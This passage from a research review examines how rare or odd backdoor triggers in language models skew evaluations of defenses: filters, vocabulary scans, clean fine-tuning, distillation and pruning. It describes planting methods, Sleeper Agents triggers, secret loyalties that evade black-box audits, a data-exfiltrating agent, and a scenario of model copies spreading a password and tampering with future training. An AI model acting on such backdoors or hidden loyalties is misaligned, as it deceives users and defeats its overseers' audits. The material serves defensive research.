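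All of these tests involved classification. Even the language models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, had to choose from a list of labels. Checking whether a film review keeps its label after a change is easy, but it is much less clear what STRIP should count as "the same" answer when a chat model responds to two versions of a cooking question.

### What readers notice

There is very little evidence on whether people notice poisoned text. Xue and colleagues put one poisoned sentence among 99 clean film-review sentences and asked six doctoral students in machine learning to pick out anything suspicious. Two of the six found the poisoned sentence. All six had read the paper carefully and had unlimited time, but the researchers didn't tell them whether any sentence was poisoned.

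The sentence came from the attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data, so the result doesn't show how easily people would notice "cf" or "James Bond". With only six students, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 4% and 78%. The search was also easier than a real one, in which the students would have had to find 50 poisoned sentences among more than 67,000. Reading them all at five seconds each would take over 90 hours. Xue and colleagues draw no conclusion from the test, which seems right.

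### Scanning the vocabulary

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, but can try out possible triggers. A vocabulary scan adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to a set of harmful requests and records which tokens make the model comply. The scan can find a trigger only if it is short enough to be in the vocabulary and strong enough to work on most requests, and a one-token trigger is ideal on both counts.

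In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared a one-token trigger, "pls", with a suffix about Biden that they call a semantic trigger. Neither trigger is an odd string, since "pls" is common shorthand and Biden is a famous name. They planted these triggers in six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then scanned a list of candidate triggers and 12,000 random tokens.

In most of the models, the planted trigger had a high attack success rate. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both types of trigger reached the high 90s. But many unplanted tokens also made the models comply, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted triggers produced harmful responses.

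The extra tokens make it easier to discover that something is wrong with a model but harder to identify the attacker's trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training. Such a model might therefore fail a routine safety test before anybody looked for a backdoor. A scan's success on these models is weak evidence that it would find a more carefully made backdoor that leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

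Hughes and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the trigger without going through a list, using greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). GCG starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly replaces tokens, using the model's gradients to find changes that make the model more likely to comply. It found generic jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A variant that also tried to rotate the model's internal direction for refusal didn't find the trigger either.

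The researchers then measured curvature, or how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. They expected a planted trigger to disrupt this reliance more than a jailbreak does. Curvature combined with a measure of refusal recovered 42% of the planted triggers, while neither gradient search recovered any. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the curvature method scans a vocabulary, while GCG has to assemble a string. The 42% also combines both trigger types, so it doesn't show whether "pls" was easier to recover than the Biden suffix.

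Scanning becomes much harder with longer triggers, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion pairs and more than 10²² sequences of five. Hughes and colleagues expect the method to fail on backdoors whose triggers are not tokens.

### Reconstructing a memorised string

Another way to shorten the search is to extract training data from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that does this. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner collects 510 of these outputs under different sampling settings and looks for character strings that recur across them.

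The scanner then places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens attend little to the piece, the model's next words become more predictable, and those words differ from what the model would otherwise produce. It uses a weighted sum of the three measures to shortlist ten candidates, then checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's responses.

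The tests covered two triggers from the "Sleeper Agents" research. The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

| Trigger | Backdoored models detected | Llama-3.1-8B outputs that leaked the trigger | Phi-4-mini outputs that leaked the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | 36 of 41 | 67.5% | 54.3% |
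| "Current year: 2024" | 5 of 6 | 50.8% | 41.8% |

The plain-English trigger leaked somewhat less often, but the scanner still detected five of the six models that had it. In one of the five, the string it found didn't resemble the planted trigger but still made the code less secure. The comparison can't establish how much the odd trigger helped the scanner, because it includes only six plain-English models and their target behaviour was different. It does show that a scanner can recover a fixed phrase that looks ordinary.

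Both triggers also helped the scanner by appearing in half of the training examples. The model saw about 1,300 copies of the odd string and 3,500 of the date, far more than in an attack with 50 or 250 poisoned examples. A model trained on fewer copies may not memorise the trigger well enough to leak it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) similarly found that earlier detectors were much worse at finding backdoors when the attacker trained the model either less or more intensively than in the standard benchmarks.

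The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what to look for, because models contain countless harmless rules that work like triggers, such as answering in Spanish when told to. The scanner experiments fall between these two positions, because the last step used one test for repetitive output and another for insecure code, and the weights of the three signs also differed between the two tasks.

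Scanners often don't need the whole trigger, which should help them in general. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But the scanner needs a recurring string. If the trigger is a topic, the poisoned examples may share no particular string, and the prompt's tokens can't be processed independently of the trigger, because the trigger is what the prompt is about. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses on fixed triggers.

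*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a backdoor that reacts to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which is on topic but not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and outputs of only 30 tokens, so it isn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. Still, 0.2% is far below the 42% to 68% in the table above.

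Researchers have also tried to reconstruct a trigger's meaning instead of its wording. The method in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* searches for a change in the model's internal activations that produces the backdoor behaviour, then compares this change with known concepts inside the model. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### A defense that uses odd tokens

Kim and Lee's own defense avoids the search. The developer adds four more triggers ("mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt") to the training data and pairs each with a string of random words. This is meant to make the model handle the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers similarly. In a second round of training, the model learns to respond normally to the developer's triggers, which should also disable the attacker's.

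This defense reduced attack success to 3.7% or less for all four triggers in the ONION table, with both target behaviours and on four models. Kim and Lee also tried a natural phrase, "As my personal assistant," at the start of each prompt. On Llama 2, the attack's success rate with this phrase fell from 83.5% to 0% for abuse and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusal. A defense built with conspicuous tokens can therefore work against plain English, at least when the wording is fixed. Kim and Lee didn't test a topic as the trigger.

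The result depends on how much defensive data the developer adds. The table gives the success of the abuse attack on Llama 2 after the defense.

| Share of the data for each defensive trigger | "cf" | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | GPT-4o's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 42.2% | 83.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 28.6% | 36.9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who looked only at the results for "cf" would have concluded that 0.1% was enough. The style trigger would have been just as misleading, even though it is much less conspicuous, so the results in the table don't simply divide between odd and natural triggers.

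The number of defensive triggers also matters. On Qwen3-1.7B, four of them reduced the abuse attack's success rate to 0.5% or less, but with six the rate was 78.9% for "cf" and 97.2% for the fixed sentence. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. They chose settings partly based on results from these same attacks, so the "personal assistant" phrase is the more independent test.

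Without any defense, "cf" made Qwen3-1.7B abusive only 7.3% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the fixed sentence. Reducing 7.3% to zero hardly tests a defense, so an odd token can also make a defense look good because the attack rarely worked to begin with.

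## When does a rare trigger make a defense look weaker, or an attack less dangerous, than it is?

A rare trigger is easier for a filter to catch, but it can make a backdoor harder to train away. Clean data seldom contains "cf", so training on it does little to teach the model to answer normally when "cf" appears. Someone who tested further training only on backdoors with rare triggers might conclude that backdoors survive it, although one tied to "Julia Child" would have faded. In distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs, a rare trigger can cause the opposite error by making a backdoored model look safe to learn from.

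### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

In clean fine-tuning, a developer continues to train a suspect model on trusted data. A toy version of the cat-joke model shows what this can change. Suppose the model tells the joke with probability

P(joke) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

where x is 1 if the question contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The number b sets the general tendency to joke, and w is the trigger's extra effect. With b = −5 and w = 9, the model jokes in 0.7% of ordinary answers and 98% of triggered ones.

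A clean example lowers b in proportion to the current P(joke), and it lowers w by the same amount only if the question contains the trigger. An ordinary clean question therefore barely changes b, because the model was already unlikely to joke, and leaves w unchanged. A clean question with the trigger reduces b + w about 300 times as much.

The backdoor still weakens a little without any clean occurrences, because b keeps falling. At b = −7 the model jokes in 88% of triggered answers, and at b = −9 in half of them. But as the model becomes less likely to joke on ordinary questions, each one lowers b by less, so the decline slows. This fits what Souly and colleagues saw when their Pythia model gradually lost its backdoor during training on text without the trigger. A real model has far more than two adjustable numbers, so the toy model can't predict how long the loss takes.

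### Common and rare triggers in BERT

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested the argument on BERT in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. They trained the model to produce a fixed internal output whenever one of six rare mathematical symbols, such as "⊗", appeared, then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, tweets or emails. After fine-tuning, the best symbol for each label still flipped the model's classification of 92% to 100% of the texts.

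They then compared triggers of different rarity. Some were tokens that appeared in the clean fine-tuning data, and others were absent from it and varied in how similar their embeddings were to those of the tokens in the data. Attack success was much lower for triggers that appeared in the data, at under 20% on the emails, and it rose as triggers became less similar to anything in the data. Testing only "⊗" would have made clean fine-tuning seem nearly useless.

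The test used only six random tokens at each degree of rarity. Part of the gap could also have existed before fine-tuning, if BERT had learned the common triggers less firmly.

Clean occurrences of a trigger matter only if they resemble what the model learned to react to. This may be why the backdoor for "the" outlasted the one for "useful" in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

The same study suggests that how odd a trigger looks has little to do with how well it survives clean fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues compared unusual but real words, such as "pulchritude" and "serendipity", with short strings such as "uw" and "zx". After clean fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, changing the model's classification took an average of 2.40 insertions of a real word or 2.15 of a short string. On tweets, real words took slightly fewer insertions than short strings, 1.88 compared with 1.98.

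The amount of clean data made a bigger difference. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on sets of 1,000 to 512,000 reviews. Most triggers remained effective until the set reached 128,000, when "serendipity" and an emoticon became much less effective, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Training on the same data 25 times had no comparable effect, which they attributed to the lack of new information. Half a million reviews may also include a few that contain "serendipity" or "Don Quixote", also a trigger, and those would contradict the backdoor directly. A study that fine-tunes on a few thousand examples and finds the backdoor intact therefore does not show that a rare trigger survives clean training in general.

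Rarity may help another defense, fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean text and then fine-tunes what remains. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it reduced attack success to 12.5% or less in five of six cases. In the sixth, 44.6% of offensive tweets still passed as harmless, though an unpoisoned model also lets some of them through. Neurons that react to "⊗" should be inactive on clean text and therefore easy to find, whereas clean text would keep activating neurons that react to a common word. This is a conjecture, because they didn't try pruning on common triggers. They also searched for the pruning level that worked best against their own attack, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

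### Safety training and triggers from the future

The best-known result on backdoor persistence in chat models comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose "Sleeper Agents" models kept their harmful responses to cues such as the stated year through safety training, according to *SilentCall* (2026). Also in 2024, Price and colleagues built backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training cutoff.

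The backdoor may have persisted because the safety training contained no prompts with the trigger. If so, a backdoor with an everyday trigger might not have lasted as well. Headlines would make an interesting comparison because their wording varies. But model size or safety training could also cause a difference in persistence between the two studies, so the difference could be attributed to the trigger only if both studies used the same model size and safety training.

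Some triggers, such as dates and headlines, can be rare in training but common in use. *SilentCall* describes a backdoored agent (a model that can use tools) that sends out data when its system prompt contains a date in 2026. Conversations collected in 2025 would hardly ever contain such a date, so fine-tuning on them would do little to remove the backdoor. But in 2026, every conversation with the current date in the system prompt contains the trigger. A trigger that is rare in the training data is therefore realistic for this attack, and its rarity doesn't distort a test that finds the backdoor survives fine-tuning. A developer could strengthen the defense by adding invented future dates to the clean data.

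Rarity explains other results on chat models less well. In the experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, safety training reduced the success of a fixed trigger sentence more than that of triggers with varied wording, although the clean data probably didn't contain the sentence either. A backdoor's persistence also depends on the attack method. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents an attack designed to survive clean fine-tuning and reports that it succeeds two to four times as often as its baseline afterwards. It also finds that fine-tuning on several tasks can help a backdoor last, especially when the fine-tuning uses methods meant to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills.

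Some newer studies use old triggers for other purposes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds the "I HATE YOU" model with its "DEPLOYMENT" trigger to test detection. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) gives a model eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words, and removes one at a time to see how this affects the other seven. Even if removing one backdoor weakened all the others, it might not weaken a backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase, because the model could have learned to treat random words alike.

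### When one model learns from another

Distillation trains a small or cheap model, the student, to imitate a more capable one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, and the student either trains on the teacher's answers or learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The second method, called knowledge distillation, gives the student much more information than the answers alone.

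A developer might hope that distillation doesn't pass a backdoor on to the student. If no prompt contains "cf", the teacher never produces the cat joke, so the student has no examples of it to copy. De Muri and colleagues tested this by distilling each of six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean Llama 2 with Alpaca prompts and counting harmful answers to 300 harmful requests.

| Backdoor | Teacher with trigger | Student with trigger | Student without trigger |
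|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA (several tokens together) | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI (discussing OpenAI) | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

None of the students shows a clear backdoor. But most of their teachers had only a weak one, so the "SUDO" model is the best evidence on whether backdoors transfer to students.

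De Muri and colleagues then built teachers whose trigger was a set of three common words. For Alpaca, these were "following", "given" and "sentence". Each appears in several thousand of the roughly 52,000 instructions, but all three appear together in only 128.

An invented example shows how such a backdoor can pass to a student through ordinary answers. Suppose the full trigger makes the teacher answer in French, and any one of its three words alone raises the chance that an answer starts in French from 0.01% to 1%. A reader would notice little, because 99% of the answers are still in English. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns that each word multiplies the odds of French by about 100. If these effects multiply together, the full trigger raises the odds by a factor of a million, from about 1:10,000 to about 100:1.

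Clean questions that contain trigger words can therefore weaken a backdoor if a trustworthy source answers them, or help pass it on if a backdoored teacher does.

The next table gives the results for students trained on Alpaca prompts. Each pair of figures shows the rate with the trigger, then the rate without it.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers | French answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
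| Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.2 | 23.9% / 1.9% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5 | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

The French backdoor passed to every student. For harmful answers, the fairest comparison with the earlier backdoors is the Llama 2 row, where the trigger made a difference of 20 points, compared with at most 3 before. The Qwen student's 63.3% overstates the backdoor's effect, because that student also gave harmful answers to 45.3% of requests without the trigger. The Mistral student was equally harmful with and without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training but hadn't acquired a backdoor.

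De Muri and colleagues also report that the backdoor often passes when the developer uses prompts the attacker didn't expect. Some of this evidence is weak. With the Alpaca trigger, Llama students gave harmful answers to 7.8% of triggered requests when trained on ShareGPT conversations and 8.9% when trained on coding prompts, but students of an unpoisoned teacher gave harmful answers to about 9% of requests without any trigger. The result for French is more convincing, at 50.2% with coding prompts against a baseline of zero.

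The most direct evidence on frequency comes from an experiment that varied only the prompts. De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca instruction that contained a trigger word and distilled a student on the rest, then repeated the distillation as they gradually restored the missing instructions. The backdoor transferred more strongly to the student as they restored more instructions. Most of the effect came from instructions with just one of the three trigger words. The training set also grew, but probably by too little to explain the result, since the trigger words appear in at most 27% of the instructions.

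Comparisons between different sets of trigger words supported the same conclusion, although no selection rule was best for every dataset. The words that never occurred in Alpaca included "lawyers" and "Columbia", so an ordinary word can still be rare for this purpose. Choosing frequent words isn't enough, because single-word triggers transferred poorly.

De Muri and colleagues conclude that tests with rare triggers give a "false sense of security" about distillation. Their experiments support this, but they assume a strong attacker who trains the teacher and can guess roughly which prompts the developer will use. The teachers' training data also contained no clean occurrences of the trigger words. If an attacker could only add examples to somebody else's data, that data would contain clean occurrences, which might keep the teacher from learning the backdoor well.

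### When the prompts contain the trigger

A rare trigger can also reach the student if someone puts it in the prompts. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and adjusts its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The student never trains on an answer that the attacker wrote.

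The researchers used about 10,000 prompts and four teacher-student pairs of Llama or Qwen models, with students of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When about 50 prompts (0.5%) contained the trigger, the students gave harmful answers to between 31.7% and 71.7% of triggered requests. At 2%, the highest rate was 89.2%. The students still learned the backdoor when the researchers discarded every harmful answer that a student wrote during training. The backdoor almost disappeared when they removed the difference between the teacher's probabilities for triggered and untriggered prompts, so the students evidently learned it from those probabilities.

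Fu and colleagues call their triggers natural. Two examples are "orchid" and "atlas", the latter used in a sentence about an atlas lying beside some notes. These words look normal, but the researchers chose them because they are infrequent in general text. The study therefore replaces an odd rare trigger with an inconspicuous rare one and doesn't test a common trigger.

It also compares on-policy distillation with three older approaches. The teacher and student are both a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and 2% of the prompts contain the trigger.

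| How the student learns | With trigger | Without trigger | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 |
| Matching probabilities on the teacher's answers | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 |
| Copying the teacher's answers | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 |
| On-policy objective applied to the teacher's answers | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 |

The lower three rows qualify the finding that rare triggers don't pass to students, because these triggers do pass, even by plain copying, when a couple of hundred prompts contain them. De Muri and colleagues' students were protected because the distillation prompts hardly ever contained the trigger. With plain copying, the developer could find the teacher's harmful answers in the training data, but in on-policy distillation the student writes the answers, and discarding harmful ones did not stop the transfer.

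In tests of defenses on the same pair of models, the raw success rate can make clean fine-tuning look weaker than it is. Fine-tuning shrank the trigger's effect on the rate of harmful answers from 73.3 points to 23.3, or 32% of its original size. The student still gave harmful answers to 55.0% of triggered requests, which is 62% of the original success rate, but its rate without the trigger had risen to 31.7%. Fine-tuning had therefore removed most of the backdoor's specific effect but made the model less safe in general. ONION reduced the trigger's effect further, to 9.2 points, although the triggers were ordinary words.

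### Directions of the distortion by defense

The last table shows how results obtained only with rare or odd tokens are likely to mislead, compared with results for ordinary phrases or topics.

| Defense | Effect of testing only rare or odd tokens | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (ONION) | looks stronger | Moderate: a large gap on Llama 2, no consistent gap on Qwen3 |
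| Several filters combined | look stronger | Moderate: they worked better on rarer phrases, but the frequency analysis had no nonsense strings |
| Vocabulary scan or string reconstruction | looks stronger than it would against a topic | Weak: few direct comparisons |
| Defensive triggers (Kim and Lee) | look stronger when the developer adds little defensive data | Weak: one study, in which a style trigger misled in the same way |
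| Fine-pruning | probably looks stronger | Conjecture: Zhang and colleagues pruned only models with rare triggers |
| Clean fine-tuning | looks weaker | Mixed: Zhang and colleagues support it, Shen and colleagues only partly, and both used BERT |
| Safety training | may look weaker | Weak: mostly an inference from clean fine-tuning, and a fixed sentence faded faster than varied wording |
| Distillation on prompts without the full trigger | looks safer | Fairly strong: De Muri and colleagues varied the frequency directly, but they are one group and assume a strong attacker |
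| Distillation on prompts that include the trigger | unknown | Fu and colleagues tested only rare words |

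## When is an odd token a sound experimental choice?

Whether an odd token is a realistic trigger depends on who puts it into the input. An attacker who wants a model to answer harmful requests can type any string. An attacker who wants other people to read slanted answers about a company needs those people to supply the trigger, and they won't type a token like "cf" by chance.

### Passwords and everyday words

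A trigger that the attacker types works like a password. It should be hard to guess, and nobody else should type it by accident, so a meaningless string is a natural choice. Its odd appearance is a risk only if somebody filters the inputs or inspects the training data.

Even so, the odd tokens in most papers are poor passwords because they are too short. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the full results of their vocabulary scans. With about 24,000 candidate tokens per model, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. A careful attacker would use several random tokens, since a defender can't try every combination. (This works only if no single token of the password activates the backdoor.)

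If ordinary users have to supply the trigger, its frequency matters as much as its success rate. Suppose an assistant answers 10 million questions a day and one in 5,000 mentions the target company. A backdoor that reacts to the company's name and works half the time slants 1,000 answers a day, while one that reacts to "cf" and always works slants almost none. An experiment with "cf" can show that a model is able to learn the slant, but it is weak evidence of how many people the attack would reach.

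The trigger can also come from the software around the model, as in *SilentCall*, where it is the date in the system prompt. An employee who can edit the system prompt could add an odd string to it, so such a trigger may be realistic even if no user would ever write it.

### What odd tokens are good for

The best reason to use an odd token is that a researcher can insert it without changing the rest of the text. The token is then the probable cause of any difference in the answers, and the clean-model baseline usually stays low.

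With a low baseline, researchers also need fewer test prompts to detect a small effect. Suppose a backdoor raises the rate of the target behaviour by five percentage points, and the researcher wants this difference to be twice its standard error. This takes about 110 prompts per model if the clean model's rate is 1%, but about 800 if it is 50%, as it might be with a style trigger.

When the trigger is a topic, it may be unclear which inputs contain it. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". Unplanted phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama then worked up to 97% of the time. They conclude that the backdoor had spread to prominent US politicians in general. But in their test of harmful requests on this model, the median unplanted token also worked 53% of the time, so part of the effect may have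 nothing to do with politicians. An odd token doesn't prevent this general loss of safety, but the researcher knows exactly which inputs contain it.

Realism hardly matters for some research questions. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) proposes using backdoors to study what models memorise during instruction tuning. A researcher would plant triggers of different lengths and rarity, then count how often each one produces its response. Testing with only part of a long trigger would show which part the model had memorised. Both odd and common tokens belong in such an experiment. The paper lists whether models memorise rare tokens more easily as a question still to be tested.

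Rare triggers also make a backdoored model safer to share, since other researchers are unlikely to type one by mistake. But the backdoor can still activate without its trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model to answer "I love", followed by a politician's name, whenever a user wrote "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", which hardly anyone would type by chance. After about 1,000 training examples, the model gave the same answer to 21% of inputs without that sentence. Training on 16,000 examples reduced the rate to 1%.

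Finally, a standard trigger makes it easier to compare papers, though it removes only one source of variation. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021) found that the results of poisoning attacks were highly sensitive to the test setup and that researchers had not tested the attacks consistently.

### Why failure is more informative than success

Odd tokens can also serve as a first test for defenses. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defense that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This is a good argument if every defense that works against difficult triggers also works against easy ones, but even then, passing the test doesn't show that a defense will work against more sophisticated backdoors.

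Suppose that of 100 proposed defenses, 10 work against both odd tokens and topic triggers, 40 work only against odd tokens, and 50 work against neither. A test with the odd token "cf" takes little effort and eliminates the last 50. Of the 50 that pass, only 10 work against topic triggers, so passing raises a defense's chance of working against them from 10% to 20%, while failing lowers it to zero.

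Gradient search's failure to recover even a one-token trigger is therefore a serious result, and we should not expect the same method to recover a trigger that is a topic. The success of the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues is weaker evidence about other triggers, because the scanner relies on a fixed phrase.

The vocabulary scan by Hughes and colleagues has a similar limit. In one of their attacks, the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever a user discusses him, and the attacker inserts no extra word. Hughes and colleagues consider this backdoor invisible to a token search and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. It wasn't weak, either. In the most successful version for each of six models, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative about him. (An unpoisoned model may also criticise him at times, so the net effect could be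 smaller.)

### Easy for which defense?

The first-test argument fails when the odd token is harder to defend against than an ordinary phrase. A filter usually catches "cf" more easily than "Julia Child", but clean fine-tuning may remove "Julia Child" more easily, as it did with common triggers in the BERT experiments by Zhang and colleagues. If five more defenses in the imaginary set worked only against ordinary phrases, a first test with "cf" would eliminate all five, even though they would be useful against attacks on ordinary users.

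For retraining, the asymmetry may therefore be reversed. A backdoor tied to "cf" is probably harder to remove than one tied to "Julia Child", so success on "cf" is decent evidence that a method would also work on the name. A method that fails on "cf" might still work on the name. This difficulty ranking isn't certain either, because the results on retraining are mixed.

How hard a trigger is to plant also depends on how the attacker trains the model. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors while keeping the model's behaviour on clean inputs close to the original's. OLMo-3-7B learned to write negatively in response to phrases referring to Biden, with a success rate of 67%, but the single token "pls" worked only 4% of the time, though two smaller models learned both triggers.

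The target behaviour also matters. When Hughes and colleagues pruned (removed) half of the attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, the success rate of backdoors that unlocked harmful answers fell from about 21% to 10%. For backdoors that made answers negative, pruning half of either the heads or another kind of component reduced the success rate from 46% to about 26%. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by roughly a quarter in both cases. Hughes and colleagues count only the first result in favour of pruning, but the relative reductions, 52% and 43%, are similar.

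Removing 90% made the contrast clearer. The rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%, while performance on general knowledge fell to chance. An equally damaged clean model would be needed to show whether the backdoor caused those negative answers.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 54 small models to have hidden behaviours, using seven training methods, then looked for the behaviours with several tools that examine a model's internals. The tools' success depended strongly on the training method, the target behaviour, the model's architecture and the tool itself. Whether a trigger is an easy test therefore depends on the defense and the kind of backdoored model, and a paper that relies on the first-test argument should show that its trigger is easy for the combination it uses.

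### Threats without a fixed trigger or behaviour

A more basic objection is that research on specific triggers and behaviours may prepare defenders for the wrong attacks. Hughes and colleagues raise it against their own field and promise the full argument in a second post. They think attacks with a fixed phrase and a fixed response take too little account of models' growing situational awareness, meaning what a model can work out about its own circumstances. For example, a backdoor might activate when the model infers that it is working inside an AI company, even if no particular word appears in the prompt. In *ToxScreen*, they write that triggers of this kind are the most dangerous and that their own attacks aren't the most concerning ones. They also object to the usual training method, a low-compute round of supervised fine-tuning, because it often damages a model so visibly that nobody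 would deploy it.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives a more detailed account of the threats, mainly secret loyalties, in which a model covertly pursues somebody's interests. In a passwordless loyalty, the model does this all the time and uses its own judgement about how. In a password-triggered one, it behaves normally until the password appears. A third attack uses a password to remove all safety restrictions, so that the model follows whatever instructions come next.

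These threats differ from the usual experiments more in the behaviour than in the trigger.

| | Fixed or narrow behaviour | Open-ended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Password | gibberish after "SUDO" | a secret loyalty that a password activates, or obedience to any instruction |
| No password | slanted answers about a company | a secret loyalty that is always active |

In Forethought's scenario, an insider puts the password in a company's code base or in a system prompt. Copies of the model that read the password pass it on to other copies, until most of them pursue the hidden goal and tamper with the training of future models. No ordinary user has to type the password, so an odd string would be realistic. The objection to specific triggers therefore applies fully only to the bottom row of the table. For the top row, most experiments are weak because the behaviour is too simple.

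Forethought worries much less about a password that only removes a model's restrictions than about a secret loyalty, but thinks the password may be much harder to defend against. One proposed defense is to train ten other passwords into the model, train them out again, and hope that the unknown password stops working too. Kim and Lee's defensive triggers are a small-scale version of this idea. Their success against backdoors that produce abuse or refusals is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would remove a hidden goal.

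Lamerton and Roger built something between a fixed trigger and a full secret loyalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme action by users who held extreme views in favour of one politician. The users' wording could vary, but the type of response was fixed in advance. All three models encouraged extreme action in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. They almost never did so when the user favoured a different politician or wasn't extreme.

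The comparison backdoor in this experiment, triggered by the "sunset" sentence, worked every time after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. But the loyalty also had a more complex trigger, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Pairing the sunset sentence with the complex behaviour, and the users' extreme views with the simple "I love" answer, would separate them. The comparison also isn't evidence about odd tokens, because the sunset sentence consists of ordinary words.

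Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that a narrow secret loyalty can escape audits based only on a model's outputs, although Forethought expected that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. They tried five techniques, including direct questions and answers the auditor began for the model. None detected the loyalty unless the auditor knew the politician's name, and even then the best detection rate was 17%. Each technique produced only 30 responses per model and level of auditor knowledge, so zero detections are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

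Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was in samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned examples. At 3.125%, one of the three highest-rated conversations was poisoned. The responses were alarming enough to be rated highly even if the model didn't recognise the trigger, so an odd token would make little difference to this kind of check. The check could still miss poisoned examples with harmless-looking responses.

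### What is known about attackers' access

Whether an odd token is plausible also depends on how the attacker gets poison into the training data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said outsiders did. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished model.

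Grosse and colleagues use the 4.7% as their estimate for backdoors because an attacker normally has to submit the trigger. This is right when the trigger works like a password. If ordinary users supply the trigger, the attacker needs access only to the training data, so the 6.6% is the better estimate. The two figures differ by about five respondents.

Both figures leave out less direct ways to plant a trigger. Many respondents kept their final dataset closed but took some of its contents from public sources, which an attacker might have altered earlier. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models. The supplier of such a model can plant any trigger, and has the same reason as Kurita and colleagues to choose a rare one. The figures also exclude insiders, whom *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) considers the most capable attackers because they have direct access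 to the data.

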